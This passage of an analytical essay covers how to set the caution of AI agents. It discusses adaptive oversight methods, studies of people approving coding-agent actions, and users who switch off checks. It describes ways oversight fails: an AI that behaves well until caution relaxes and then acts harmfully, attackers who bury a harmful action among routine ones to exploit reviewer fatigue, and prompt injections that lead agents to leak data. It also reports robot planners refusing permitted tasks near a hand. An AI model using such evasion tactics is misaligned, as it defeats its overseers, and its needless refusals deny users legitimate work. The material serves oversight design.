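| Planner | Total reward | Times exposed to a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking lists | 9,861 | 39 |
| Fixed lists | 191 | 90 |
| Most probable type only | −7,782 | 241 |

The lists shrank fastest in the first 500 steps. The planner with shrinking lists also earned most when the observations were less regular and when the maps were larger.

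Fixed caution was again less safe than adaptive caution. The fixed planner always used the one type of sensing that was tolerable against every threat, but the right type for a known threat was more informative and less risky. Learning may help much less in a problem where the useful action is always the riskier one. The simulations also favoured learning because the true threat type was always on the list and never changed.

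The same method applies to the reviewer from the cost calculation. Suppose the designer thinks the reviewer is equally likely to catch 90, 60 or 20 percent of bad actions, and expects 90. Because of the 20 percent case, the robust policy is to refuse everything, at a usefulness cost of 0.79 per action. The designer then plants bad actions among the reviewer's work, and the reviewer catches the first three. The probability of the 20 percent case falls to 0.8 percent. If the designer removes cases with a probability below 1 percent, the worst remaining catch rate is 60 percent, above the break-even rate of 50.5 percent. The robust policy is now to allow the actions, and the usefulness cost is zero.

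Three planted actions were enough to reach the result that took nine catches out of ten in the earlier audit, but only because the list of possible reviewers is so short. It omits, for example, a reviewer whose true catch rate is 45 percent, which is below break-even. That reviewer would still catch all of the first three planted actions 9 percent of the time.

The other danger is that a removed type never comes back. If a reviewer is attentive for three prompts in the morning and skims in the afternoon, the designer will have already ruled out the careless type by the time it applies. Giving older evidence less weight, as Fisac and colleagues do, would allow that type to return.

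The designer also needs a way to collect this evidence. The aircraft keeps observing however cautious it is, but an agent that refuses every action produces no evidence of what its reviewer would have caught. Without planted actions or a period of limited use, it would stay cautious forever, even with an excellent reviewer.

### Setting a target for violations

Calibrated Collective Oversight, the method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, increases caution when something goes wrong and reduces it when nothing does. It doesn't infer what kind of overseer it has.

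At each step, an agent has several possible actions, including a safe default such as doing nothing. The agent gives each action a score U for how useful it is. A group of overseers, who may be people or weaker AI models, also score each action. The penalty Δ for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between their score for that action and their score for the default. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

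U − λΔ

where λ is the level of caution. At λ = 0, the system ignores the overseers. When λ is high enough, it always chooses the default. The penalty counts differences in either direction, so an action that the overseers consider better than the default gets a penalty too.

After each action, the system observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing went wrong, and updates its caution:

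new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the loss rate the designer will tolerate, and η sets the size of the steps. With α at 5 percent and η at 0.1, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so λ stays level when one action in twenty is a violation. If the agent would violate the rules more often than that when left alone, λ falls during runs of safe actions until violations return. Over a long run, the system therefore tends to reach the tolerated rate, so a designer shouldn't set α higher than the loss rate they want.

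The long-run guarantee needs a level of caution, λ_safe, at which the system never chooses a harmful action. After n actions, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ_safe − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the starting level. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses. With λ_safe at 1 and the same settings as before, a system that starts with no caution has a limit of 16 percent after 100 actions and 5.1 percent after 10,000. If it starts at λ_safe, the limit after 100 actions is 6 percent. But it then relaxes slowly, and after 100 safe actions λ is still at 0.5. A short project might be over before the user sees much benefit. Larger steps would speed this up, but each violation would then cause a bigger jump in caution.

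### Why weak overseers force more caution

How high λ has to go depends on how well the overseers distinguish harmful actions from the default. Let B be the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the default, and κ the smallest penalty that any harmful action receives. Then a λ of B/κ is always enough for safety:

λ_safe ≤ B/κ

Suppose an agent scores a harmful action at 1, a harmless action at 0.5, and the default at 0. The harmless action has a penalty of 0.5. If the overseers give the harmful action a penalty of 4, a λ of 0.25 is enough to rule it out, and the system chooses the harmless action, which has a value of 0.375. If weaker overseers can't tell the two actions apart and give the harmful one a penalty of only 0.5 as well, λ has to reach 2 to rule it out. The harmless action then has a value of −0.5, so the system chooses the default. No λ would make the system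 choose the harmless action, because both actions have the same penalty and the agent scores the harmful one higher.

The automatic adjustment keeps the violation rate near the target even with poor overseers, but the user gets less done. To recover that usefulness, the designer needs overseers who notice more, because changing λ won't help.

### The results in a text game

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* reports a test on a text adventure in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. One AI model chose the actions and five calls to a weaker model acted as overseers, each looking at one concern, such as honesty or harm. The loss counted only avoidable violations, meaning those beyond what the least harmful option would have involved. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 steps:

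| Policy | Violations | Highest λ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the safest action | 0 percent | – | 35.0 |
| Target of 5 percent | 6.2 percent | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| Target of 10 percent | 10.9 percent | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| Target of 15 percent | 12.7 percent | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5 percent | – | 54.0 |

Always choosing the safest action reduced reward by 19 points compared with no oversight. The 5 percent target recovered 4.5 of those points, and the 10 percent target recovered 14. At 15 percent there was no measurable loss of usefulness, and violations were still well below the rate without oversight. Reward at 15 percent was 1.5 points higher than with no oversight, but that difference means little because the reported margins were 7 to 13 points.

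These runs started with λ at zero, so the system learned caution by committing violations instead of starting cautious and relaxing. The runs probably missed the 5 percent target because 100 steps gave the early violations little time to average out. In a separate test on software repairs, some of which contained deliberate security holes, violations also stayed close to the targets, and the agent fixed more problems when the target was looser.

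### When relaxing is unsafe

In both tests, the researchers knew immediately whether each action was a violation, but an overseer in ordinary use often doesn't. If people notice only a share s of violations, the system adjusts until the noticed rate matches the target α, and the true rate can be as high as α/s. If people noticed only 17 percent of violations, the rate at which fresh testers in Anthropic's study stopped dangerous commands, a 5 percent target would allow a true rate of 29 percent. That is higher than the 21.5 percent rate at which the agent in the text game committed violations with no oversight, so the agent would lose all its caution while still meeting its target on record.

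Random errors in recording losses matter less, because they average out over time. Delays in reporting losses are also manageable over a long run. If every loss is reported within D actions, the limit on the average loss over n actions rises by D/n. A delay of 50 actions adds half a percentage point over 10,000 actions, but 50 points over the first 100. The agent may repeat the same mistake many times before anyone reports the first one.

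Relaxing is also unsafe when a single failure is catastrophic. The system finds out that its caution is too low only when something goes wrong, and the limit on losses always allows about one violation, even if the target is one in a million and λ starts at the safe level. One violation is acceptable if it is a badly named file, but not if it is the deletion of a company's only database. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* warns that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes and recommends monitoring for them separately.

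The hardest case is an AI that can behave well until caution falls. With the settings above, 200 safe actions take λ from 1 to zero. The AI can then carry out 22 harmful actions in a row before λ climbs back to 2 with the weak overseers from the example, or three with the better overseers. Neither sequence breaks the guarantee, which limits the average number of violations but not their timing. The software test didn't show how well the method works against an AI that waits, because the planted attacks came at random, whatever the level of caution.

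Attackers can exploit a good record because it belongs to an account. A thief who steals a trusted developer's password also gets the relaxed rules that the developer earned. Systems that shrink a list of possible overseers as evidence arrives have the same weakness, because they may have ruled out a malicious overseer long before the theft.

A designer can still relax caution where harm is visible, limited and reversible, such as edits to files under version control. For deletions without a backup or changes to who has access, a minimum level of caution that good behaviour cannot lower is safer. The system then still loses some usefulness, but only on actions where learning from a mistake would come too late.

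### Robots that would not work near a hand

Caution that never adjusts can make a capable system useless for a whole kind of work. In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested five leading AI models as planners for a real robot arm on 13 tasks, many of them with hidden hazards. They ran each task once without extra protection and once with LEASH, which adds three automated checks. These cover the task, each action, and steps that may be irreversible, such as opening the gripper. The planner and the checks shared a written safety policy.

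Two of the tasks involved knives near a person's hand. In one, the robot had to move a cleaver around the hand and into a basket. In the other, it had to put a small knife down close to the hand. The knives were silicone props, and the equipment included a half-body mannequin. Four of the five planners never completed either task safely, with or without LEASH. Often they made no attempt, and sometimes they lifted the arm and then declined, or left the knife far from the hand. In simulation, two of these planners rarely declined such tasks.

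With LEASH, the same four planners did no harm and safely completed 11 of the 13 tasks, failing only the two knife tasks. The fifth planner, Grok 4.7, still did harm in 5 of its 13 runs. One run per task is little evidence, and no harm in 13 runs is consistent with a true harm rate of up to about 21 percent.

Without LEASH, the planners' caution was also badly directed. Models refused to move a knife around a hand but carried milk over a power strip or dropped a phone into water. LEASH corrected many of these mistakes but didn't make the planners more likely to work near people, even though its policy required them to look for a safer way to do an acceptable task before refusing it.

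Zhu and colleagues describe this as a failure to balance safety with collaboration. LEASH cannot correct it through experience, because it compares each safety score with a fixed threshold, however often similar movements have gone well. A robot using the confidence method could start with a wide detour, monitor whether the hand stays still, and shorten the detour as its predictions prove accurate. It would still need to keep the blade at least a fixed distance from the hand, because a person can move their hand faster than the robot can learn that its prediction was wrong.

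## Measuring how people approve the actions of AI agents

The calculations so far have mostly assumed a catch rate. Coding agents are a good place to measure one because they constantly ask people for approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in commercial use and found that 15 ask the user to approve individual actions. When Claude Code asks about each action, one request to reorganise part of a program can produce dozens of approval prompts.

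An agent that asks about every action is cautious about its own judgment but optimistic about the reviewer's. It relies on the hundredth answer as much as the first, even though each question uses up some of the reviewer's attention. In the notation V(π, m), the reviewer model m has mostly been held fixed across policies π. With approval prompts, however, m depends on π, because the policy determines how many questions the reviewer gets. A catch rate measured under one policy may therefore be wrong for another.

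### What an approval rate can show

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August it put the figure at 97 percent, and Anthropic took this as a sign that many people click without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it. If a share p of proposed actions are harmful, and the reviewer stops a share c of the harmful ones and wrongly rejects a share f of the good ones, then

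approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − c)

Suppose 1 action in 100 is harmful. A reviewer who stops every harmful action and wrongly rejects 2 percent of the good ones approves 97 percent of prompts, as does a reviewer who stops no harmful actions and rejects 3 percent of the good ones. If the rejection rate for good actions stays the same, stopping every harmful action instead of none lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is just as hard to interpret, since it could come from less careful users or from an agent that proposes fewer bad commands.

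Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, but only 3 percent of individual actions. This suggests that people review plans more carefully. However, users may reject a plan just to have it changed, and routine commands give them little to disagree with.

Studies that follow the same reviewers over time share this weakness. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pieces of agent-written code in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. The number of comments per review fell by 22 percent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about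 everything.

Yu and colleagues think approval rates most likely rose out of habit as workloads grew. Their main evidence is that the people whose approval rates rose most also wrote fewer comments. But better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments, and the study didn't measure code quality. Distinguishing careless approval from deserved approval requires knowing which actions were harmful.

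### People against an automatic check

Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, which its August post describes in full, meets this condition. The testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research company that recruited them replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 percent). Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

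The check looks for several kinds of risky action, which Anthropic groups as follows:

- destroying data or sending it outside the organisation
- weakening security, for example by turning off logging
- using things the agent has no reason to trust, such as passwords it happens to find
- avoiding a required review, or affecting other people's work on shared systems

In one case inside the company, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account.

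Testers and the check also tended to miss the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, but testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the check missed. If their errors had been independent, testers would have refused about 16 of those. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. For commands like these, adding a person to the check would demand a lot of attention and add very little protection.

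The testers' low score may exaggerate how careless developers are, since the testers had no project of their own to lose. The fall from 17 to 5 percent over a long session may be due to fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, the people who saw the command late may have been those who click fastest.

A more serious gap is that the August comparison gives no rate of false blocks. A check that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic's March account does give such figures, for an earlier version of the check. A quick filter first looks at each action, and a slower step then reconsiders whatever the filter has flagged:

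| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data-theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5 percent | 6.6 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Filter and slower step | 0.4 percent | 17 percent | 5.7 percent |

The slower step makes the check more useful but less protective. If 10 out of 10,000 actions are overeager, adding the slower step avoids about 810 false blocks but lets through about one more overeager action. That tradeoff is worthwhile if the action misnames a file, but not if it deletes a customer database. A false block usually does little harm, because the agent looks for another way to do the task.

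The 17 percent comes from only 52 actions. Anthropic found them in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out harm that nobody noticed. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the same check, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic's, partly because the check never sees some file edits. (Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project without a check, since developers can usually undo those edits.)

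### Evidence from ordinary use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model judged how harmful each action was and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the order could reverse if the safety system flagged automatic sessions more often. For example, if it flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of automatic ones, 10,000 manual sessions would include about 6.3 with serious harm, and 10,000 automatic ones about 7.2. Users also chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

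Among business customers, users of the automatic check submitted about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. But these users chose to adopt the check, and teams that already delegate a lot to agents have the most reason to stop answering prompts. The number of pull requests also doesn't measure how valuable the changes were. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits if customers leave the agent running for longer. The 25 percent figure may still be accurate, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how much usefulness is lost to manual approval.

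Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Anthropic models succeeded with the automatic check on. Without it, only 0.09 percent succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the models themselves were responsible for nearly all of the resistance. The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the check is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files, using a tool that steals data, before running its tests. The command looks like an ordinary part of the task, and Willison doesn't see how any version of the check could stop it.

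### What the reviewer gets to see

People can miss a harmful command because the approval prompt doesn't contain enough information to recognise it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt had too little information for the user to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

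Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much it helps to have better information. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are allowed, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know where the file came from.

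Eighty volunteers each judged six harmful and six legitimate requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Harmful requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0 percent | 91.7 percent | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 43.3 percent | 90.0 percent | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5 percent | 87.5 percent | 38.6 seconds |
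| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2 percent | 85.8 percent | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The combined statement's advantage over the log could be due to chance, because the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Both fuller prompts also took the volunteers clearly more effort than the short description did.

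The earlier reviewer example assumed that reviewers approve every good action. With a false-rejection rate f, allowing actions under review is worth

0.99(1 − f) − 2(1 − c)

per action, where the 2 is still a 1 percent chance of a harm of 200. The measured rates give these values:

| Who reviews | Catch rate | False rejections | Value per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6 percent | not reported, taken as 0 | −0.74 |
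| Volunteers with the short description | 45 percent | 8.3 percent | −0.19 |
| Volunteers with the combined statement | 75.8 percent | 14.2 percent | 0.37 |
| Automatic check, on the testers' commands | 89 percent | 0.4 percent, from the March data | 0.77 |

Refusing everything is worth 0, so at these stakes people are too unreliable to be worth asking when they see the short description, but worth asking when they see the combined statement, even though they then reject more good actions. The 0.37 does not account for the 33 seconds of someone's time. If a minute of that person's attention is worth more than about 0.66 on the same scale, refusing everything is better.

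Comparing the rows doesn't rank the reviewers fairly, because the reviewers judged different actions. Half of the requests that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers saw were harmful, which would make reviewers more watchful. A developer who sees one harmful command a week would probably catch a smaller share of them.

### When more questions make oversight less safe

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled the effect of prompts on the reviewer. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score, lets low-scoring actions run and passes the rest to a person. The share it passes on is the **escalation rate**. After ℓ prompts, the reviewer recognises a dangerous action with probability

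r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of prompts they can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th prompt, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

If the guard passes on too little, dangerous actions run without anyone seeing them. If it passes on too much, they reach a reviewer who is too tired to notice. Turan ran the model on 125 proposed actions:

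| Capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at that rate | Danger let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 prompts | 64 percent | 56 percent | 69 percent |
| 25 prompts | 64 percent | 42 percent | 57 percent |
| 50 prompts | 72 percent | 22 percent | 39 percent |

An extra prompt does harm only if it comes before a dangerous action. Suppose the 60th of 100 commands is dangerous and the reviewer's capacity is 25 prompts. If the agent asks about every command, the reviewer has a 30 percent chance of catching the dangerous one. If a guard sends only a third of the commands to the reviewer, the dangerous one is about the 20th prompt, and the reviewer is certain to catch it. The guard therefore helps unless it has more than a 70 percent chance of letting that command run without asking.

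An attacker can exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the guard sent 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard sent 26 percent, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. An attacker who can generate enough actions will eventually get past either guard.

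None of these results comes from human reviewers. Turan chose the fatigue curve and labelled the 125 actions himself, and a language model scored most of the difficult ones. Three other "reviewers" were also language models, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a rule-following person, and they often disagreed about which actions were risky. As Turan acknowledges, the finding that asking about everything isn't best depends on the assumed fatigue. The best rates of 64 to 72 percent aren't targets for a real product, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous. Where danger is rare, a good guard could probably refer far fewer actions to a person.

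*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared several approval policies under another assumed fatigue model, and the ranking of the policies changed with the model's fatigue settings. Showing fewer prompts helped only if the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered.

The experiment with Anthropic's testers matches the direction of Turan's curve but not its starting point. Turan assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but even the fresh testers were far below the break-even catch rate. At those stakes, tiredness explains only a small part of the problem, so a designer who sends fewer prompts also needs better prompts or another kind of check.

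### What developers report about their own habits

Surveys can cover real projects, which the experiments don't, but they depend on what people believe or admit about themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, but 64 of them (61 percent) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

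Careful code review therefore can't replace careful approval. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. One type of action out of seven was enough to count toward the 61 percent, so the figure doesn't mean that most careful reviewers approve everything blindly. Among all the developers, 36 percent often approved internet access or connections to outside tools without close review, and 21 percent did the same when an agent asked to read passwords and other sensitive files.

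Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, although the difference remained when they controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes in the code were less likely to approve four of the more serious types of action unchecked.

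*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 percent skim them, and 20.6 percent approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). About three quarters said they check more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain wider access, and 63.6 percent do so when a request is unexpected. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who reads every request called it "exhausting".

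These answers suggest that developers pay most attention to unfamiliar requests, which is sensible if the requests they skim are harmless. But familiar-looking requests can also be dangerous. An attacker who knows these habits would make a harmful request look routine and send it near a deadline, when several interviewees said they barely look at requests.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, because it may come from fatigue or time pressure. Some systems learn from past approvals which actions to stop asking about. If a tired developer approves forty deletions without checking them, such a system would treat those approvals as evidence that deletions are safe and ask about them less often.

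### A test protocol

A designer could use the following test to measure their own product's catch rate and the usefulness lost under each approval policy.

1. Choose the policies to compare, such as asking about everything, asking only about risky actions, relying on an automatic check, and combining the check with a person. Assign people to them at random, so that enthusiasm for a policy can't explain the results.
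2. Write down what the task permits, then plant actions that clearly go beyond it. As in the earlier audit, base them on real incidents and mix obvious ones with subtle ones, including some that are harmful only because of earlier steps. Change only the text of the prompt, so that nothing harmful runs, and plant one or two per session, so that people don't learn to expect them.
3. For each planted action, include a harmless one that looks similar. The share that people refuse gives the rate of false rejections.
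4. Choose the position of each planted action at random, and vary the number of prompts separately from the time on task. For example, the planted action could follow 20 or 80 prompts, after half an hour or two hours of work. Otherwise the designer can't tell whether to send fewer prompts or shorten the sessions.
5. Record the time that people spend on each prompt and the time that the agent spends waiting. Have someone who doesn't know which policy applied judge how much of the work is finished and correct.
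6. Count every harmful action that would have run, including those that the policy never asked about.

For the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17 to 5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level, the designer needs about 105 planted actions at each of the two positions. The answers should come from different people, since several answers from one person carry less information. The earlier method for finding a lower limit on a catch rate applies to each position separately.

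The designer can then score each policy by its average value per action:

(1 − p)(1 − f) × w − p(1 − c) × h − t × s

Here w is the value of a good action, h is the harm of a bad one, t is the seconds of human attention per action, and s is the value of a second. The test measures c, f and t, but the share of harmful actions, p, has to come from real use. Comparing the results at the expected catch rate and the lowest plausible one fills in the four-number table from the cost calculation.

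Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared ways of approving an agent's actions in a small test with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For another, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person, including all seven excessive ones. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

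| | Excessive actions blocked | Prompts | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 59.6 percent | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| AI model decides what to ask | 53.9 percent | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 39.6 percent | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve each action completed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions, and those with the AI model completed 96.9 percent. Compared with the AI model group, people who reviewed each action blocked 0.4 more excessive actions per person, but completed 0.3 fewer necessary ones and took 22 seconds longer. Asking for approval each time is therefore better only if an excessive action does more harm than losing about three quarters of a necessary action and 55 seconds of the user's time. The study's main comparisons were between the third group and each of the others, so this small difference may be due to chance.

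The excessive actions in Yan's study also show why planted actions should be clearly harmful. Almost nine in ten people who were asked to approve each action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many users might welcome it, so counting approval as a failure makes people look more careless than they are.

The third group received far fewer prompts than the first, yet approved a larger share of the excessive actions it was asked about, 66.8 percent compared with 40.3 percent. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came back to them. The two approval rates aren't strictly comparable, because Yan recruited some of this group later than the others and its members saw only the actions their own rules sent them. Even so, a designer who modelled only fatigue would have expected people with fewer prompts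 to be at least as careful.

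## Counting the users who turn to less safe alternatives

The examples so far have given refusal a value of 0, which assumes that a refused user always gives up on the task. But a developer whose agent won't delete a folder can switch off the agent's checks, try another company's agent, or download a model that no company supervises. The harm the designer wanted to prevent can then happen anyway, with no reviewer to catch any of it.

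The **displacement share**, s, is the share of refused or delayed users who do the same thing by a less safe route. In the reviewer example, allowing an action under review was worth 0.99 − 2(1 − c), where c is the catch rate. With no reviewer, c is 0 and the action is worth −1.01 on average. If a share s of refused users go ahead without a reviewer and the rest give up, refusing is worth −1.01s per action. Allowing is better when 0.99 − 2(1 − c) is greater than −1.01s, which simplifies to

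c > 0.505(1 − s)

| Displacement share | Value of refusing | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.505 |
| 0.2 | −0.20 | 0.404 |
| 0.4 | −0.40 | 0.303 |
| 0.8 | −0.81 | 0.101 |
| 1 | −1.01 | 0 |

In the last row, every user goes ahead even if refused, so even relying on a reviewer who catches one bad action in a hundred is better than refusing.

At a displacement share of 0.4, the usefulness cost of refusing with the expected reviewer rises from 0.79 to 1.19 per action, and the protection gained falls from 1.01 to 0.61. Refusing is now justified only if the chance that the reviewer is worthless exceeds 66 percent, up from 44 percent.

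Once displaced users are counted, refusing may no longer be the robust policy. If the designer allows for any catch rate and any displacement share s between 0 and 1, both policies have a worst-case value of −1.01, so the worst-case method gives no reason to prefer either. A designer who assumes the worst about reviewers but sets s to zero is being very optimistic about users, because this assumes that none of them turn to a less safe alternative when refused.

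### Which users leave

The formula assumes the displaced actions have the same mix of good and bad as before. If 40 percent of the good actions go ahead elsewhere but 80 percent of the bad ones do, refusing is worth 0.99 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.8, or −1.20. That is worse than running everything with no reviewer, because most of the useful work is lost while most of the harm still happens. If only 20 percent of the bad actions go ahead, refusing is worth almost exactly zero. The two shares are probably similar when bad actions are accidents, since the user doesn't know which actions are bad, but someone who means to do harm has more reason than most to look for another tool.

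The formula also assumes that a bad action stays stopped once the reviewer stops it. This is reasonable if the reviewer is the user, who has just decided against the action. But if an automatic check blocks it, the user may take it elsewhere, as they might after a ban. Suppose the same share s of blocked bad actions go ahead anyway. Allowing under review is then worth 2c(1 − s) − 1.01, and the break-even catch rate goes back to 0.505 for any s below 1. So displacement lowers the threshold only to the extent that people accept the refusal of one action more readily than a ban on all of them. They may well do so if the check explains what would have gone wrong, but a designer should measure the two shares separately.

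Delay can also drive users to less safe alternatives. With the fullest prompt in the last section, human approval was worth 0.37 per action. If a share s of users get tired of the prompts and switch them off, the policy is worth 0.37(1 − s) − 1.01s, which falls to zero when s reaches 27 percent.

### When the alternative is a worse tool

The less safe route may also be less capable. Let u be the value of a good action done that way, as a share of its value with the original agent, and d the harm of a bad action on the same basis. Refusing is then worth s(0.99u − 2d), and allowing under review is better when

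c > 0.505 − s(d − 0.495u)

At a displacement share of 0.4, the results are:

| The alternative | Value of refusing | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| As useful and as harmful | −0.40 | 0.303 |
| Half as useful, half as harmful | −0.20 | 0.404 |
| As useful, half as harmful | 0.00 | 0.503 |
| Half as useful, as harmful | −0.60 | 0.204 |
| 80 percent as useful, 150 percent as harmful | −0.88 | 0.063 |

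Refusing is more attractive when the alternative is less harmful, but less attractive when the alternative is less useful, because displaced users then do the same damage and get less done. However, a less useful alternative should also attract fewer users. If halving its usefulness u also halves the displacement share s to 0.2, the break-even catch rate is 0.35 instead of 0.204. A designer therefore can't hold s fixed while changing u.

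Some refused users will do the job by hand. They don't count towards s if that route is safe, but their work still has value. If 40 percent do so and each action done by hand is worth 0.3, the value of refusing rises from −0.40 to −0.28 in the first row, and the break-even catch rate rises to 0.363.

### Developers who switch off the prompts

Users of coding agents can very easily switch to a less safe alternative, because it is often a setting in the same program. Claude Code has an option to skip all permission checks, though Anthropic warns that this can lead to destructive results and should be done only in isolated environments. Anthropic presented its automatic check as a middle path that is less risky than skipping every check. Using the figures from the last section, moving an action from no check to the automatic check gains 1.78, while moving it from a well-informed human reviewer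 gains 0.40. The benefit of the automatic check therefore depends on what its users relied on before, and Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of developers who were skipping checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents misusing files and shows how users come to give up protection. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking permission. The study attributes this to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session. Other users removed a sandbox, which limits the files a command can reach, after it kept blocking legitimate work. One user turned off deletion protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

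The displacement share can't be calculated by dividing 80 by 290, which gives 28 percent, because the researchers collected only reports of problems and had no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Most of the reports (205) came from the issue pages of software projects, and the rest came from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. Suppose the 80 reports came from sessions without prompts and the other 210 all came from sessions with prompts on. If one session in twenty runs without prompts, such sessions lead to reports about seven times as often as the others. If half of all sessions run without prompts, they lead to reports only 0.4 times as often. The 80 reports are consistent with both cases, so a designer can't use them to estimate how common or how dangerous it is to switch prompts off.

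The designer needs to know what fraction of the people who met a refusal or a delay switched the prompts off because of it. Even a perfect count of sessions without prompts wouldn't show this, because it would include people who switched the prompts off on the first day and never waited for one. The same problem arises with employees who use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. Some turned to these tools after the approved one refused, but others may have preferred them from the start, and a survey that measures only whether people use them counts both groups together.

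The file-damage study also suggests a way to reduce the number of users who turn to less safe alternatives. Its experimental file system, YoloFS, keeps an agent's changes in a holding area until the user accepts them, and asks permission only for sensitive access, such as reading a password. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as usual while interrupting the user less. Fewer interruptions give people less reason to turn protection off, but the test did not measure how many developers would keep the system running.

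### How good the free alternative is

If every company refuses a user, that person can still turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. No provider can then block a request or withdraw the model. The quality of these models sets a rough limit on how much a refusal can achieve.

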